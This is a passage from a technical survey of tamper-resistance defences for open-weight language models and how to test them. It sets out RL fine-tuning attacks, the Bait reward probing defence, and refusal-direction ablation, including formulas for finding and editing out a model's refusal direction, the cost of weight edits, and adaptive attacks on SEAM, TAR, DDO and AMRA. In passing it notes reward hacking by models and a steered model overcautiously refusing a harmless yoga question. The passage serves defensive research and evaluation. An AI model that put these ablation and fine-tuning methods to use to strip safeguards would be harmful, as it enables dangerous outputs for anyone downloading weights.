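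TokenBuncher adds noise to make raising the entropy less useful to an attacker. Even when a refusal token has nearly all the probability, the other tokens keep their relative order, so suppressing the refusal brings back sensible harmful words first. The noise component therefore trains the model to give the refusal token 99% of the probability and scatter the remaining 1% at random over the vocabulary. An attacker who suppresses the refusal then gets random tokens, which turn the answers into gibberish.

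In the main test, which covered three models, four RL algorithms and two benchmarks, TokenBuncher's harmful score never exceeded 2%. The defence also did little damage to the models before any attack. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 89.4% to 87.6%, and the model still complied with 96.0% of the safe prompts in XSTest, a test for excessive refusal, compared with 59.6% for the SEAM version. The protection against RL also remained after ordinary fine-tuning on harmless tasks.

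TokenBuncher worked less completely on a distilled DeepSeek reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, which still gave some harmful answers before the RL attack. The attack barely raised the defended model's harmful score on StrongREJECT, from 12.1% to 12.5%, whereas it raised the undefended model's score from 37.4% to 70.0%.

The noise mattered more than the main scores indicate. When the team removed it, the model's harmful score on StrongREJECT after GRPO was still only 2.2%, but the model answered 46.7% of the WMDP-evil questions correctly, three times the rate of the ordinary model before any attack. Low entropy had apparently preserved refusals to open-ended requests but not to multiple-choice questions. With the noise, the attacked model scored 8.0% on WMDP-evil and its accuracy on GSM8K fell to 68.8%, so TokenBuncher is partly a self-destruction defence.

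### Adaptive attacks on TokenBuncher

Feng and colleagues then changed the attack in ways an informed attacker might try. The table lists the highest harmful scores on Qwen2.5-7B for each kind of change. The standard attack on the undefended model reached 45.0% on HarmBench and 78.6% on StrongREJECT.

| Change to the attack | HarmBench | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|
| More random sampling | 1.8 | 3.1 |
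| More answers per prompt | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Longer training, up to 500 steps | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| New prompts in plain language, slang or dialect | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| New prompts with role-play and invented scenarios | 13.5 | 14.1 |
| Extra reward for high entropy | 0.2 | 1.6 |

The entropy reward is the most convincing of these tests because it targets the mechanism behind the defence. Without the noise, it raised the harmful score on StrongREJECT to 71.9%. With the noise, the score stayed below 2%, and GSM8K accuracy fell to 58.4%. The noise therefore seems to work as intended, at least against this version of the attack.

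The role-play prompts exposed a weakness, which the team fixed by adding a tenth of those prompts to the defence's training data. This brought the scores down to 0.5% and zero. Like the patch for TAR, the fix shows that a defender can protect against a known kind of attack. But someone who downloads the weights can choose prompts after the defender has finished, and the 14% came from a standard attack that nobody had tuned for this kind of prompt. A search starting from that attack could well find a stronger one.

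The team left out several other obvious variations. It changed one thing at a time and didn't vary the learning rate. When it sampled more answers per prompt, it used fewer prompts in each batch to fit the available memory, but an attacker with more memory could increase both. When training the reasoning model, it based the reward only on the final answer. Liu and colleagues found that also scoring the reasoning raised the success of an attack on the undefended Qwen3-8B from 69.7% to 84.0%, so the TokenBuncher test may have used the weaker version of the attack.

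SFT followed by RL is a more serious challenge, since a little SFT can restore the varied, compliant answers that RL needs. When Feng and colleagues ran up to 2,000 steps of SFT before the RL attack, harmfulness returned but general ability fell. They then added SEAM's self-destruction term to TokenBuncher, which made even a small amount of SFT much more damaging. They acknowledge that an attacker can still get harmful-sounding answers by accepting a less capable model.

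The experiment lacks an important control, an undefended model that went through the same SFT before RL. It instead compares the defended models with an undefended model that went through RL alone. Ability means accuracy on GSM8K and MATH, and the team's earlier SFT attack at the same learning rate had cut an undefended model's GSM8K accuracy by more than half. Much of the loss of ability may therefore have come from the SFT, and an attacker with better training answers might avoid it. Every attack reported on TokenBuncher includes RL, so its resistance to SFT alone is unknown.

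### Reward Neutralization

*Fight Fire with Fire* (Cao, 2025) proposed a similar defence, Reward Neutralization, which uses RL to train a model to refuse very briefly and without explanation, so that an attacker's RL has little to reinforce. Cao trained the defence separately for biochemical hazards and for cybercrime, with 60 to 80 prompts each, and then attacked the defended models with GRPO for 200 steps using 20 new prompts per subject.

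A reward model rated the harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 10:

| Model | Undefended, 50 steps | Undefended, 200 steps | Defended, 50 steps | Defended, 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 8.9 | 9.0 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.5 | 7.9 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| Ministral-8B | 8.4 | 7.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The defence clearly slowed this attack, but it might not stop a longer one, because the defended Qwen model's score was still rising when training ended. The undefended Qwen model also took much longer to collapse than the other two, contrary to Cao's summary that standard models do so within 50 steps, so 200 steps may be too short a test for such a model.

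The theory behind the defence also has a gap. Cao argues that the attack will fail if the average reward stays low whatever reward function the attacker chooses. But GRPO learns from differences between rewards, however small, so a reward function that consistently scored one brief refusal above another would still give it something to reinforce. The protection comes from refusals that barely vary, which TokenBuncher trains for directly.

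Other features of the test make the scores hard to interpret. The same reward model supplied the attack's training signal and the final ratings. The attack may also have damaged both models. In the published example from step 185, the undefended model's answer was repetitive nonsense and the defended model's was a broken sentence, and Cao reports no general ability scores.

Cao reports no SFT attack and no adaptive attack. One adaptive attack would be to train the model on a subject that the defence doesn't cover. When Russinovich and colleagues trained models on a single misinformation prompt, refusals weakened across dozens of unrelated categories. A defence trained on biochemical hazards and cybercrime might therefore fail on those subjects even if the attack used neither.

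### Bait: probing a customer's reward function

A company that sells RL training runs the training itself, so it has options that the developer of an open-weight model lacks. In *Bait*, Huang, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) first showed that such services need protection. They attacked gpt-oss-20b through Tinker, Thinking Machines' commercial service, and raised its average harm score on three benchmarks from 1.9 to 66.6 out of 100. The paper gives the starting average as 0.21, but that figure leaves out the benchmark on which the model scored highest before the attack. Huang and colleagues estimate that such an attack can cost as little as $20.

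They did not test their defence on Tinker, which doesn't let customers change how the service samples answers or updates the weights. They ran it on their own system instead. Their defence, also called Bait, secretly mixes some openly harmful answers from another model into the batch that the customer's reward function scores. The provider then computes

$$\delta = \bar{r}_{\text{planted}} - \bar{r}_{\text{own}},$$

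the average reward of the planted answers minus that of the trained model's own answers. If $\delta$ is zero or positive, the provider treats the reward as harmful and reverses the sign of every reward in that group. Training then pushes the model away from the behaviour the customer tried to reinforce. The planted answers themselves play no part in the update.

At first, this rule raises false alarms on up to about 75% of groups in honest tasks, because neither the untrained model's answers nor the planted ones earn any reward. These early mistakes do little harm, since reversing the signs changes nothing when every reward is zero. As the model starts to solve the task, its answers earn more than the planted ones and the false alarms become rarer.

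In the main experiment, a fifth of the customer's prompts were harmful and the rest came from an arithmetic card game. Without Bait, the harm score rose from 6.8 to 28.6. With Bait, it stayed at 6.8, and accuracy on the game was slightly higher, at 95.7% compared with 91.9%. Bait also reduced the final harm score from 59.4 to 14.5 in a simulation of household tasks and from 61.1 to 22.0 in a simulation of online shopping. But results in these two simulations varied widely over three runs, with reported spreads of 11.5 and 14.0 points, so a persistent customer might reach a noticeably higher harm score than the average.

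On Qwen3-VL-8B, the attack reached only 11.2 even without a defence. Huang and colleagues suggest that larger models may be more robust, but the attack may have been too weak for this one. Bait's final score of 7.0 is therefore weak evidence of how well the defence would work on Qwen3-VL-8B.

Their adaptive attack, Excision, assumes that the customer knows about Bait. It sets the highest rewards in each group to zero, in the hope that these belong to the planted answers. This raised the rate of missed detections from about 5% to 30%, but the final harm score didn't increase, because Excision also removed rewards from the trained model's own harmful answers. With only one planted answer per group instead of six, Excision raised the harm score from 6.1 to 13.7.

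Excision uses only rewards to identify planted answers. A real customer can also read the answers, and early in training, when the model still refuses most harmful requests, a fluent harmful answer was probably planted. An adaptive test should therefore include a customer who tries to distinguish planted answers from the model's own by their wording. Huang and colleagues leave other adaptive attacks to future work.

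Their theoretical guarantee wouldn't rule out such an attacker. With six planted answers, it limits the chance of a missed detection only to about 10%, even in the best case, when every planted answer gets the maximum reward and every other answer gets none. The limit weakens as the customer gets better at identifying the planted answers, and beyond a certain point it no longer applies.

Bait also increased training time by 3.8% and GPU memory use by 46.7%, mainly because the provider has to keep a second model running. It does not protect open-weight models, because an attacker who runs the training can leave Bait out.

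### When an RL attack fails

A low score after an RL attack can mean that the defence worked or that the attack was poorly set up. The tester should run the same attack on the undefended model, as in an SFT test, and also look at the rewards during training. TokenBuncher is intended to make rewards identical within nearly every group, but a coarse reward function or too few samples could have the same effect. The tester should try other prompts, reward functions and sampling settings before crediting the defence.

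Rewards can also rise without the model becoming more dangerous. Feng and colleagues saw some models learn to write answers that their reward model scored highly but people judged harmless, a problem known as reward hacking, so they used a different model as the judge. In a test of a defence, reward hacking could make a failed attack look successful during training, or hide a weakness that a better reward would have exposed.

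An adaptive RL test should also combine changes. For TokenBuncher, a tester might combine unfamiliar prompts with a reward for entropy, or begin with carefully tuned SFT, and in either case then search for better settings as thoroughly as in the SFT tests. Without that search, scores of 1 to 3% show resistance only to the particular attacks tried, and the worst-case score could be much higher.

Nobody appears to have published an independent attack on TokenBuncher, Reward Neutralization or Bait, and the papers on the three defences report no tests under refusal ablation. The lack of ablation tests matters a great deal for TokenBuncher and Reward Neutralization, which their designers propose for open-weight models, but little for Bait, because customers of an RL service can't access the model's activations. Refusal ablation needs neither a reward nor varied answers, so making refusals uniform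 may not hinder it. TokenBuncher's noise might still turn the resulting answers into gibberish, but its designers tested the noise only against attacks that train the model.

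## Testing defended models with activation steering and refusal ablation

Activation steering and refusal ablation change a model's behaviour without a training run. The attacker finds a direction in the model's activations that is associated with refusal, then weakens or removes it. Kuo and colleagues broke a SEAM model's refusals this way and also attacked TAR. TAR did better than SEAM in most of their tests, but their figures for TAR conflict, and TAR had also made the model much less capable.

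### Finding the refusal direction

An activation is a list of numbers, often several thousand, so one can treat it as a point in a space with that many dimensions. To find the direction linked to refusal, researchers run the model on a set of harmful prompts $D_h$ and a set of harmless prompts $D_b$. They record the activation $h(x)$ for each prompt $x$ at the same layer and token position, and subtract one average from the other:

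$$r = \frac{1}{|D_h|}\sum_{x \in D_h} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_b|}\sum_{x \in D_b} h(x).$$

Dividing $r$ by its length gives $\hat{r}$, a vector of length 1 in the same direction. For example, if a model's activations had just two numbers, averaging (3, 4) on harmful prompts and (3, 0) on harmless ones, then $r$ would be (0, 4) and $\hat{r}$ would be (0, 1). The first entry of $r$ is 0 because the first number has the same average in both sets.

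In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that one such direction can control refusal. They studied 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed a candidate direction at every layer and token position they examined, then chose the one that worked best on a separate set of prompts. Removing this direction stopped the models from refusing most harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. One model, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. Because both adding and removing the direction changed whether models refused, it evidently helps cause refusals rather than just accompanying them.

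It is less clear what the direction represents. Harmful and harmless prompts differ in subject as well as in whether the model refuses them, and Arditi and colleagues accept that their direction might stand for "harm" or "danger". *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses the same formula but compares prompts the model refused with prompts it didn't. According to *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, so a jailbroken model can still register a request as harmful while answering it. Kabir and Tiganj (2026), in *Behind Harmful Compliance*, saw something similar in Llama-3.1-8B. After ablation, the model answered harmful requests but, when asked, rated them as policy violations almost as strongly as the original model did. In Qwen2.5-7B, ablation weakened these judgements as well as refusal.

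### Adding, removing and editing

The simplest intervention adds a multiple of the vector while the model runs:

$$h' = h + c\,r.$$

A positive $c$ pushes the model towards refusing and a negative $c$ pushes it away. In *Trojan Activation Attack*, Wang and Shu (2024) attacked chat models by adding such vectors, which they built by comparing the target's activations with those of a model without safety training. They had to search for a suitable strength, because a small $c$ has little effect and a large one makes the text incoherent.

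Ablation instead removes whatever component the activation has along the direction:

$$h' = h - \hat{r}\,(\hat{r}^\top h).$$

The term $\hat{r}^\top h$ measures how far the activation extends along $\hat{r}$. For an activation of (3, 4) and a direction of (0, 1), it equals 4. Subtracting 4 × (0, 1) leaves (3, 0).

Subtracting the fixed vector (0, 4) would have given the same result here, but the two methods differ on other inputs. A harmless prompt might produce (3, 1), which ablation changes only slightly, to (3, 0). Subtraction would change it to (3, −3), far from anything the model normally computes. Arditi and colleagues measured Llama-3-8B-Instruct's loss on ordinary text that the model had written itself. The loss was 0.195 without intervention, 0.213 under ablation and 0.441 under subtraction, although the two methods removed refusals about equally well.

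An attacker can also build the ablation into the weights. Parts of the model write to the residual stream through matrices, and the edit changes each such matrix $W$ to

$$W' = W - \hat{r}\hat{r}^\top W.$$

If a layer would have added (1, 2) to the stream, it now adds (1, 0). Once every matrix and constant that writes to the stream has been edited this way, no part of the model can write along $\hat{r}$, and the model gives the same answers as under run-time ablation. Anyone can share and run the edited weights as an ordinary model file, while an attacker can switch run-time ablation on for some prompts and off for others.

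Arditi and colleagues estimate that editing a 70-billion-parameter model costs under $5 in compute. The method requires harmful prompts but no harmful answers. On the usual benchmarks, the edited models lost less than 1% on average, and Llama-3-70B's MMLU score fell from 79.9 to 79.8. However, Qwen-7B lost six points on GSM8K, and every model did worse on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

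Their results also depended on the system prompt, a standing instruction to the model. On HarmBench, the edited Llama-2-7B had an attack success rate of 22.6% with Meta's default system prompt, which tells the model to be safe, and 79.9% without it. The Qwen models were much less sensitive to such instructions. An attacker who runs the model can delete the system prompt, so a tester who keeps it may badly understate the threat.

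### One refusal direction or several

Suppose a model's activations have three numbers and it refuses when either the second or the third is large. Removing the direction (0, 1, 0) from (3, 4, 2) leaves (3, 0, 2), and the third number may still trigger a refusal. If real models work like this, a test that removes only one direction could make a defence look resistant when a slightly more thorough attacker who removes both would overcome it.

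There is good evidence that refusal can involve more than one direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, kept the model's weights frozen and used gradients to search for directions that control refusal. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found cones of up to five dimensions. A cone here means all the directions one can make by mixing a few basis directions in positive amounts:

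$$\{\lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\}, \quad \text{leaving out zero}.$$

Ablating a direction from inside the cone tends to reduce refusals, though in larger cones more of the directions work poorly.

A cone could still reflect a single mechanism that several directions affect. Removing one direction in early layers weakened another in later layers, even when the two were at right angles. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore searched for directions that could each be removed without changing the others anywhere in the model, and found several. In Gemma 2 2B, attack success rose with each additional direction they removed, and with four or more it exceeded the rate from removing the single difference-in-means direction. Combining difference-in-means directions from different layers brought no such gain.

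*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 categories of refusal, including refusals of requests that break a safety policy, exceed the model's abilities or leave out necessary details, and finds a different direction for each. Adding any of these directions has much the same effect, making the model refuse more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. Removing one, however, leaves other components of refusal in place.

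This is consistent with the result of Arditi and colleagues, since removing one direction can be enough to break an ordinary chat model even if others exist. The other directions matter more in defended models, because a defence may move the refusal direction or spread refusal across several. The tester should therefore estimate directions again on the defended model and try removing more than one before concluding that ablation has failed. So far, the evidence that removing several directions works better than removing one comes mainly from a single small model without a special defence.

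### Ablating SEAM and TAR

Kuo and colleagues trained their own SEAM and TAR versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and attacked both, along with the ordinary model. Their TAR simulated only 4 to 16 fine-tuning steps per training round, so it may have been weaker than the original, which simulated 64.

They also changed the standard ablation by editing one layer at a time, at three strengths. The mildest removes the component along the refusal direction, as in the example above. The strongest reverses it, which would turn (3, 4) into (3, −4). With 32 layers, this gave 96 edited versions of each model. A prompt counted as a success if the judge marked any version's answer as harmful. They also tested prefilling, alone and combined with ablation. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

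| Benchmark | Model | No attack | Prefilling | Ablation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Undefended | 13 | 20 | 85 | 86 |
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2 | 6 | 73 | 73 |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5 | 9 | 26 | 28 |
| AdvBench | Undefended | 5 | 10 | 97 | 99 |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0 | 7 | 96 | 88 |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4 | 13 | 62 | 43 |
| HarmBench | Undefended | 7 | 11 | 97 | 98 |
| HarmBench | SEAM | 1 | 10 | 93 | 87 |
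| HarmBench | TAR | 29 | 27 | 33 | 38 |

SEAM made the model refuse more reliably before the attack but gave little protection during it. The model didn't self-destruct either. One ablation, chosen in advance, lowered its MMLU score only from 63.0 to 61.5.

The results on smaller models vary more. With SEAM, ablation succeeded on 38% of BeaverTails prompts on the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 68% without a defence, and on 41% on the 3-billion-parameter model, compared with 59%. On a small Qwen model with SEAM, ablation succeeded only 16% of the time, prefilling 34%, and the two together 63%. TAR gave a small Gemma model little protection, as ablation still succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 93% on the undefended model.

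*Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning*, an ICML conference paper, reports almost the same range of success rates from the same two attacks and three benchmarks. It appears to be another version of this study, so it shouldn't count as a replication.

### How much the search contributed

The 73% for SEAM does not describe any single edited model. It is the share of prompts for which at least one of 96 models gave a harmful answer, and allowing many attempts raises a success rate by itself. Kuo and colleagues also report what happens when the attacker tries only a few randomly chosen edits:

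| Benchmark | Model | 1 edit | 5 edits | 10 edits | 20 edits | All 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 4 | 16 | 26 | 39 | 73 |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5 | 12 | 15 | 19 | 26 |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 4 | 16 | 28 | 49 | 96 |
| AdvBench | TAR | 13 | 35 | 44 | 52 | 68 |
| HarmBench | SEAM | 5 | 22 | 36 | 56 | 93 |
| HarmBench | TAR | 30 | 52 | 59 | 66 | 77 |

A single random edit to the SEAM model achieved almost nothing. Evidently, either most layers are the wrong place to make the edit, or a given layer works only for certain prompts. A real attacker wouldn't choose a layer at random, but could test the candidates on a few dozen prompts, as Arditi and colleagues did to pick one direction. That attacker's success rate would be between the 4% and the 73%. This rate should be compared with the MMLU result, because both would then describe the same model.

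Kuo and colleagues conclude that the number of edits needn't grow with model size, because 20 random edits recover on average 64% of the full success rate for the 1-billion-parameter models and 66% for the 8-billion ones. But the average for the 3-billion models, calculated from their figures, is only about 43%, which weakens this conclusion.

### Conflicting figures for TAR

The main results give a success rate of 33% for TAR on HarmBench after the full search, but the results for small budgets give 77%. The latest version of the paper still contains both figures and doesn't explain the difference.

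The 77% and 33% can't both be right for the same model, prompts and judge, because five random edits already reached 52% and trying more edits can only add successes. The 77% fits the rest of its row. The 33% might come from a different TAR model, a different way of counting or a mistake. TAR's rate on AdvBench also differs, at 62% in one place and 68% in the other, while the two BeaverTails figures agree. The smallest SEAM model has three different ablation rates on BeaverTails: 23%, 38% and 43%.

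TAR's HarmBench baseline is also odd. Before any attack, the TAR model gave harmful answers to 29% of the prompts, four times the rate of the undefended model. This conflicts with the abstract, which describes success rates rising from below 10%. Depending on which figure is right, ablation either barely affected TAR on HarmBench or made it give harmful answers to most prompts.

### Does TAR resist because it is less capable?

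TAR's lower success rates on BeaverTails and AdvBench could mean that its refusals survive ablation, or that the model stops refusing but writes answers too poor for the judge to count as harmful. Kuo and colleagues favour an explanation closer to the first. They found that harmful and harmless prompts remained further apart in the ablated TAR model's activations than in the other models', and suggest that a model has to tell the two apart to refuse. But this evidence comes from a two-dimensional picture of one layer in each model, and doesn't show that the separation caused the refusals.

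Some of their other results support the second explanation. TAR lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's MMLU score from 68.0 to 47.4. Ablation then worsened the model's answers to harmless instructions, and their word overlap with reference answers fell from 28.9 to 21.6. Overlap rose slightly for the undefended and SEAM models. On the Gemma model, TAR left the overlap score intact before the attack but offered little protection.

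However, a general lack of ability can't be the whole explanation, because a weak model can easily produce text that this judge labels harmful. The undefended 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored 29.0 for word overlap, almost the same as the 8-billion-parameter TAR model before ablation. After ablation, the Llama model gave harmful answers to 68% of BeaverTails prompts, while the TAR model did so for only 26%.

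In a separate experiment on the same 8-billion-parameter model, Kuo and colleagues used a different judge, a classifier from the BeaverTails project, to score answers to held-out BeaverTails prompts. Under ablation, it marked 83% of answers as unsafe for TAR, 98% for SEAM and 99% for the undefended model. A reasonable judge wouldn't mark 83% of answers as unsafe if most of them were refusals. If the TAR model was the same in both experiments, many of its "safe" answers in the main test were probably attempts to comply that the stricter judge used there rejected as incomplete or off the point.

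TAR probably preserves some refusals, but a good part of its apparent resistance probably comes from low-quality answers. A tester could settle this by scoring refusal and answer quality separately, and by comparing the ablated TAR model with an undefended model of similar ability. If most of the failed attacks turned out to be refusals, the evidence for TAR would be stronger.

### Why resisting training doesn't protect refusals from an edit

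SEAM's trap depends on the attacker following the gradient of the SFT loss on harmful answers, but ablation doesn't use that gradient. It changes each matrix by $-\hat{r}\hat{r}^\top W$, which the attacker computes from recorded activations, and SEAM's training doesn't constrain how this change affects ordinary tasks. The change isn't small, so it could still have damaged the model, but the MMLU scores indicate that it did little harm.

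TAR, Booster and CTRAP have a similar gap because they simulate only SFT during training. They also leave in place the knowledge and the refusal behaviour that ablation exploits. Some defences train the model on more refusals, which may make it rely more on the refusal direction that ablation removes. In the experiment with the BeaverTails classifier, Kuo and colleagues report ablation rates of 79% or higher for all the earlier defences they list. RepNoise is an exception in principle because it aims to remove the knowledge, but fine-tuning tests by Qi and colleagues suggest that much of the knowledge survives.

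A defence could accidentally protect against ablation, for instance by spreading refusal over many directions. Defenders can also deliberately train models to resist ablation, as Kuo and colleagues do with abliteration-resistant tuning.

### Training-free tampering on three models

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, an ICML 2026 workshop study, tested three open-weight models whose safety comes from different sources. Qwen3.5-9B is a widely available model without an added tamper-resistance defence. SafeLM-1.7B-Instruct uses safety pretraining, which means its developers selected and rewrote the pretraining data with safety in mind. The third model is Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with a self-destruction defence.

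The study used refusal ablation and, separately, a malicious system prompt combined with prefilling. It reports substantial increases in harmful answers, but its abstract gives no figures, so readers can't rank the models or the attacks from the abstract alone.

SafeLM is the most interesting case. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining* (2025) set out to test whether some kinds of safety data spread safety signals widely through a model's activations instead of leaving them easy to steer. If they do, a model pretrained on that data should resist the removal of one direction better than a model that learned to refuse only at the end of its training. But the workshop study found that SafeLM's safeguards remained brittle, which is a reason to doubt that safety pretraining achieves this on its own. The workshop study's evidence on self-destruction defences comes from a single 1-billion-parameter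 model, but it agrees with the results for SEAM.

### When ablation is the weaker attack

On undefended models, ablation is usually no more effective than training. When Arditi and colleagues compared the two on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a classifier marked 85% of answers as unsafe after ablation and 92% after a short SFT attack. SFT also did better than the embedding attack in Hossain and colleagues' TamperBench experiments.

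Ablation's advantage lies more in preserving a model's general abilities than in making it more harmful. Kabir and Tiganj applied SFT, RL and ablation to the same two undefended models, and all three attacks raised their harmfulness scores close to the maximum. The table gives average accuracy over the five benchmarks of science questions and common-sense reasoning in their main comparison.

| Model | Before | After SFT | After RL | After ablation |
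|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.9 | 56.5 | 63.1 | 59.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.8 | 50.6 | 65.6 | 69.2 |

Ablation left both models almost unchanged, while SFT lowered the Llama model's score by 18 points. The SFT attack trained on a small set of harmful prompts and may have been badly tuned, so the size of that drop is weak evidence about SFT in general.

For defended models, the most direct comparison is again the experiment with the BeaverTails classifier, in which Kuo and colleagues ran both an SFT attack and ablation:

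| Model | SFT attack | Ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 76.6 | 99.0 |
| SEAM | 73.4 | 98.0 |
| TAR | 50.4 | 83.0 |

Ablation did better than SFT on all three models, but the comparison favours ablation. The SFT attack used one group of settings and a dataset that was nine-tenths harmless, while the ablation attack in the main experiments could search across layers and strengths. Ablation also led by 22 points on the undefended model. Much of its lead on the defended models therefore comes from the relative strength of the two attacks rather than a gap in the defences.

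SEAM also failed to stop harmful answers under SFT (73.4%), but harmfulness alone isn't a fair measure of a self-destruction defence. To show that ablation defeats SEAM where SFT doesn't, a tester would have to measure general ability after both attacks, using the best settings for each. TAR gives clearer evidence of partial protection. Although it was trained only against SFT, it cut the success of SFT by 26 points and of ablation by 16. Some of the reduction may again come from poorer answers.

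## Testing defences that were built against refusal ablation

Researchers have designed some defences specifically against refusal ablation. Some change how the model words its refusals, and some train it to keep refusing during a simulated ablation. Others disrupt the attacker's estimate of the refusal direction, either with misleading signals or by making harmful and harmless prompts look alike along that direction. Most of these defences do well against the standard attack but worse against an attacker who adapts the estimate to the defended model. Those tested against fine-tuning give little protection from it.

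### Longer refusals

Chat models usually refuse in a short, formulaic way. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, suggest that this concentrates refusal in a signal that ablation can easily find. They trained three models to give longer refusals that start with a neutral overview of the topic, then decline, then explain why. GPT-4o wrote 4,289 of these refusals, and the team added 5,711 ordinary instructions with answers to keep the models helpful.

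For the test, they computed new candidate directions on each trained model and kept the one whose removal reduced refusals most while leaving more than 70% of answers coherent. The table gives the percentage of 550 harmful questions that each model still refused after ablation, and the percentage of the extended-refusal models' answers that were coherent.

| Model | Refusals, ordinary model | Refusals, extended-refusal model | Coherent answers, extended-refusal model |
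|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 20.7 | 92.7 | 89.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.1 | 90.9 | 98.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.6 | 96.7 | 96.2 |

Ablation also did more damage to the extended-refusal models than to the ordinary ones. The Llama model's MMLU score fell from 46.4 to 41.8, and the smaller Qwen model's from 59.6 to 54.4.

The evidence that longer refusals spread the signal is weaker. Abu Shairah and colleagues found that ablation reduced the distance between harmful and harmless prompts more in ordinary models than in extended-refusal ones, and argue that this explains the result. But after ablation they were still further apart in the ordinary Llama model (83.3) than in the extended-refusal one (61.0), although the ordinary model refused far less. Their main comparison also lacks a model trained on the same prompts with short refusals, so some of the benefit may come from the extra refusal training.

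The attack removed only one direction at a time, so the study doesn't show whether longer refusals would survive the removal of several.

### Rehearsing the ablation

Kuo and colleagues apply TAR's idea of a simulated attack to ablation. In each round, their abliteration-resistant tuning (ART) ablates one layer at a time and finds the layer whose ablation makes harmful answers most likely. It then uses the ablated weights to compute an update that makes those answers less likely, and applies that update to the original weights. A second term in the training objective is meant to preserve the model's normal behaviour.

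The table gives attack success rates on BeaverTails for Gemma-3-1B, in per cent, before and after the team added ART.

| Starting model | Prefilling | Ablation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 20 → 5 | 93 → 49 | 96 → 67 |
| SEAM | 16 → 2 | 80 → 64 | 76 → 68 |
| TAR | 4 → 1 | 76 → 55 | 66 → 56 |

Kuo and colleagues say that adding ART to existing defences reduces the success of these attacks by 10% to 20%. They evidently mean percentage points, as they do elsewhere when they describe TAR's 26-point reduction in fine-tuning success as 26%. Ablation success fell by 16 points with SEAM and 21 with TAR, and the other four reductions range from 3 to 14 points.

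ART alone cut ablation success on the undefended model by 44 points, to 49%, a lower rate than it achieved in combination with SEAM or TAR. However, the model then refused 11% of harmless instructions, up from none. ART also has the same weakness as defences trained against supervised fine-tuning (SFT), because its designers tested it against much the same ablation they used in training.

### Decoys

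Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, leave the refusal mechanism alone and try to mislead the attacker. Their defence, DDO, modifies a few neurons that normally have little influence. Each modified neuron measures how strongly the activation points along the refusal direction, a quantity $a$, and adds a signal in an unrelated direction. The size of this signal is proportional to

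$$g(a) = \beta a^2 \sigma(\beta a),$$

where $\beta$ is a positive constant and $\sigma$ is a function that rises from 0 to 1. The signal is therefore small when $a$ is negative and grows roughly with the square of $a$ when $a$ is large and positive, as it tends to be for harmful prompts.

Suppose refusal adds 4 to the second number of an activation on harmful prompts and the decoy adds 40 to the first. An attacker who subtracts the averages gets (40, 4), which points almost entirely towards the decoy. Removing that direction from a refusal signal of (0, 4) leaves about (−0.4, 3.96), so the refusal signal is almost intact. Muhamed and colleagues measure this protection by how much the attacker's direction overlaps with refusal. When the attacker removes a single direction $d$, the overlap is

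$$\frac{\|\Pi_R d\|}{\|d\|},$$

where $\Pi_R d$ is the part of $d$ that lies along the true refusal directions. In the example, it is 4 divided by 40.2, or about 0.1. A stronger decoy lowers the overlap, but only for the estimate the attacker has already made.

The team optimises the decoys against a simulated ablation, which takes about two minutes on one GPU. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DDO cut the average success of standard ablation from 85.1% to 1.8%, while the MMLU score fell only from 68.1 to 66.8. DDO also cut the success of Heretic, a public tool that automatically searches for an effective ablation, from 88.7% to 18%. On five other model families, DDO kept the average success of standard ablation below 10%.

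Other defences varied much more between models. Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to divert its activations away from harmful answers, limited standard ablation to a 1.1% success rate on Llama-3-8B, but the rate was 77.6% on Qwen3-8B. A tester can't assume that a good result on one model applies to another.

### Refusal aliases

*Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) describes AMRA, a defence that disguises the refusal signal. AMRA edits the matrices that write refusal into the residual stream so that they write small random vectors, or aliases, instead. It then edits the matrices that read from the stream so that later layers still respond as if they had received the original signal.

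Truong re-extracted the refusal direction from each defended model before ablating that direction, and measured refusal with a score that is higher when the model is more inclined to refuse.

| Model | Undefended, before ablation | Undefended, after | AMRA, before | AMRA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 10.0 | 5.7 | 10.2 | 7.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.1 | −16.0 | 7.2 | −1.3 |

The results are hard to convert into attack success rates. Truong also reports rates of harmful answers, but these must describe the models before ablation, because even the undefended models score 2% or less. The ablation also looks weak on Llama, where the undefended model kept a clearly positive refusal score. The defence helped much more on Gemma, but it reduced accuracy on the GSM8K maths problems from 56.2% to 33.6%.

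Truong stresses that AMRA is useful only before the first release of a model's weights, since an attacker who already has the undefended weights can ablate those instead. The same limit applies to any defence added after release. Muhamed and colleagues assume that the attacker has no copy of the original model, yet they propose that hosting platforms apply DDO to models that others upload, and the original weights of those models may already be public.

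### Making harmful and harmless prompts overlap

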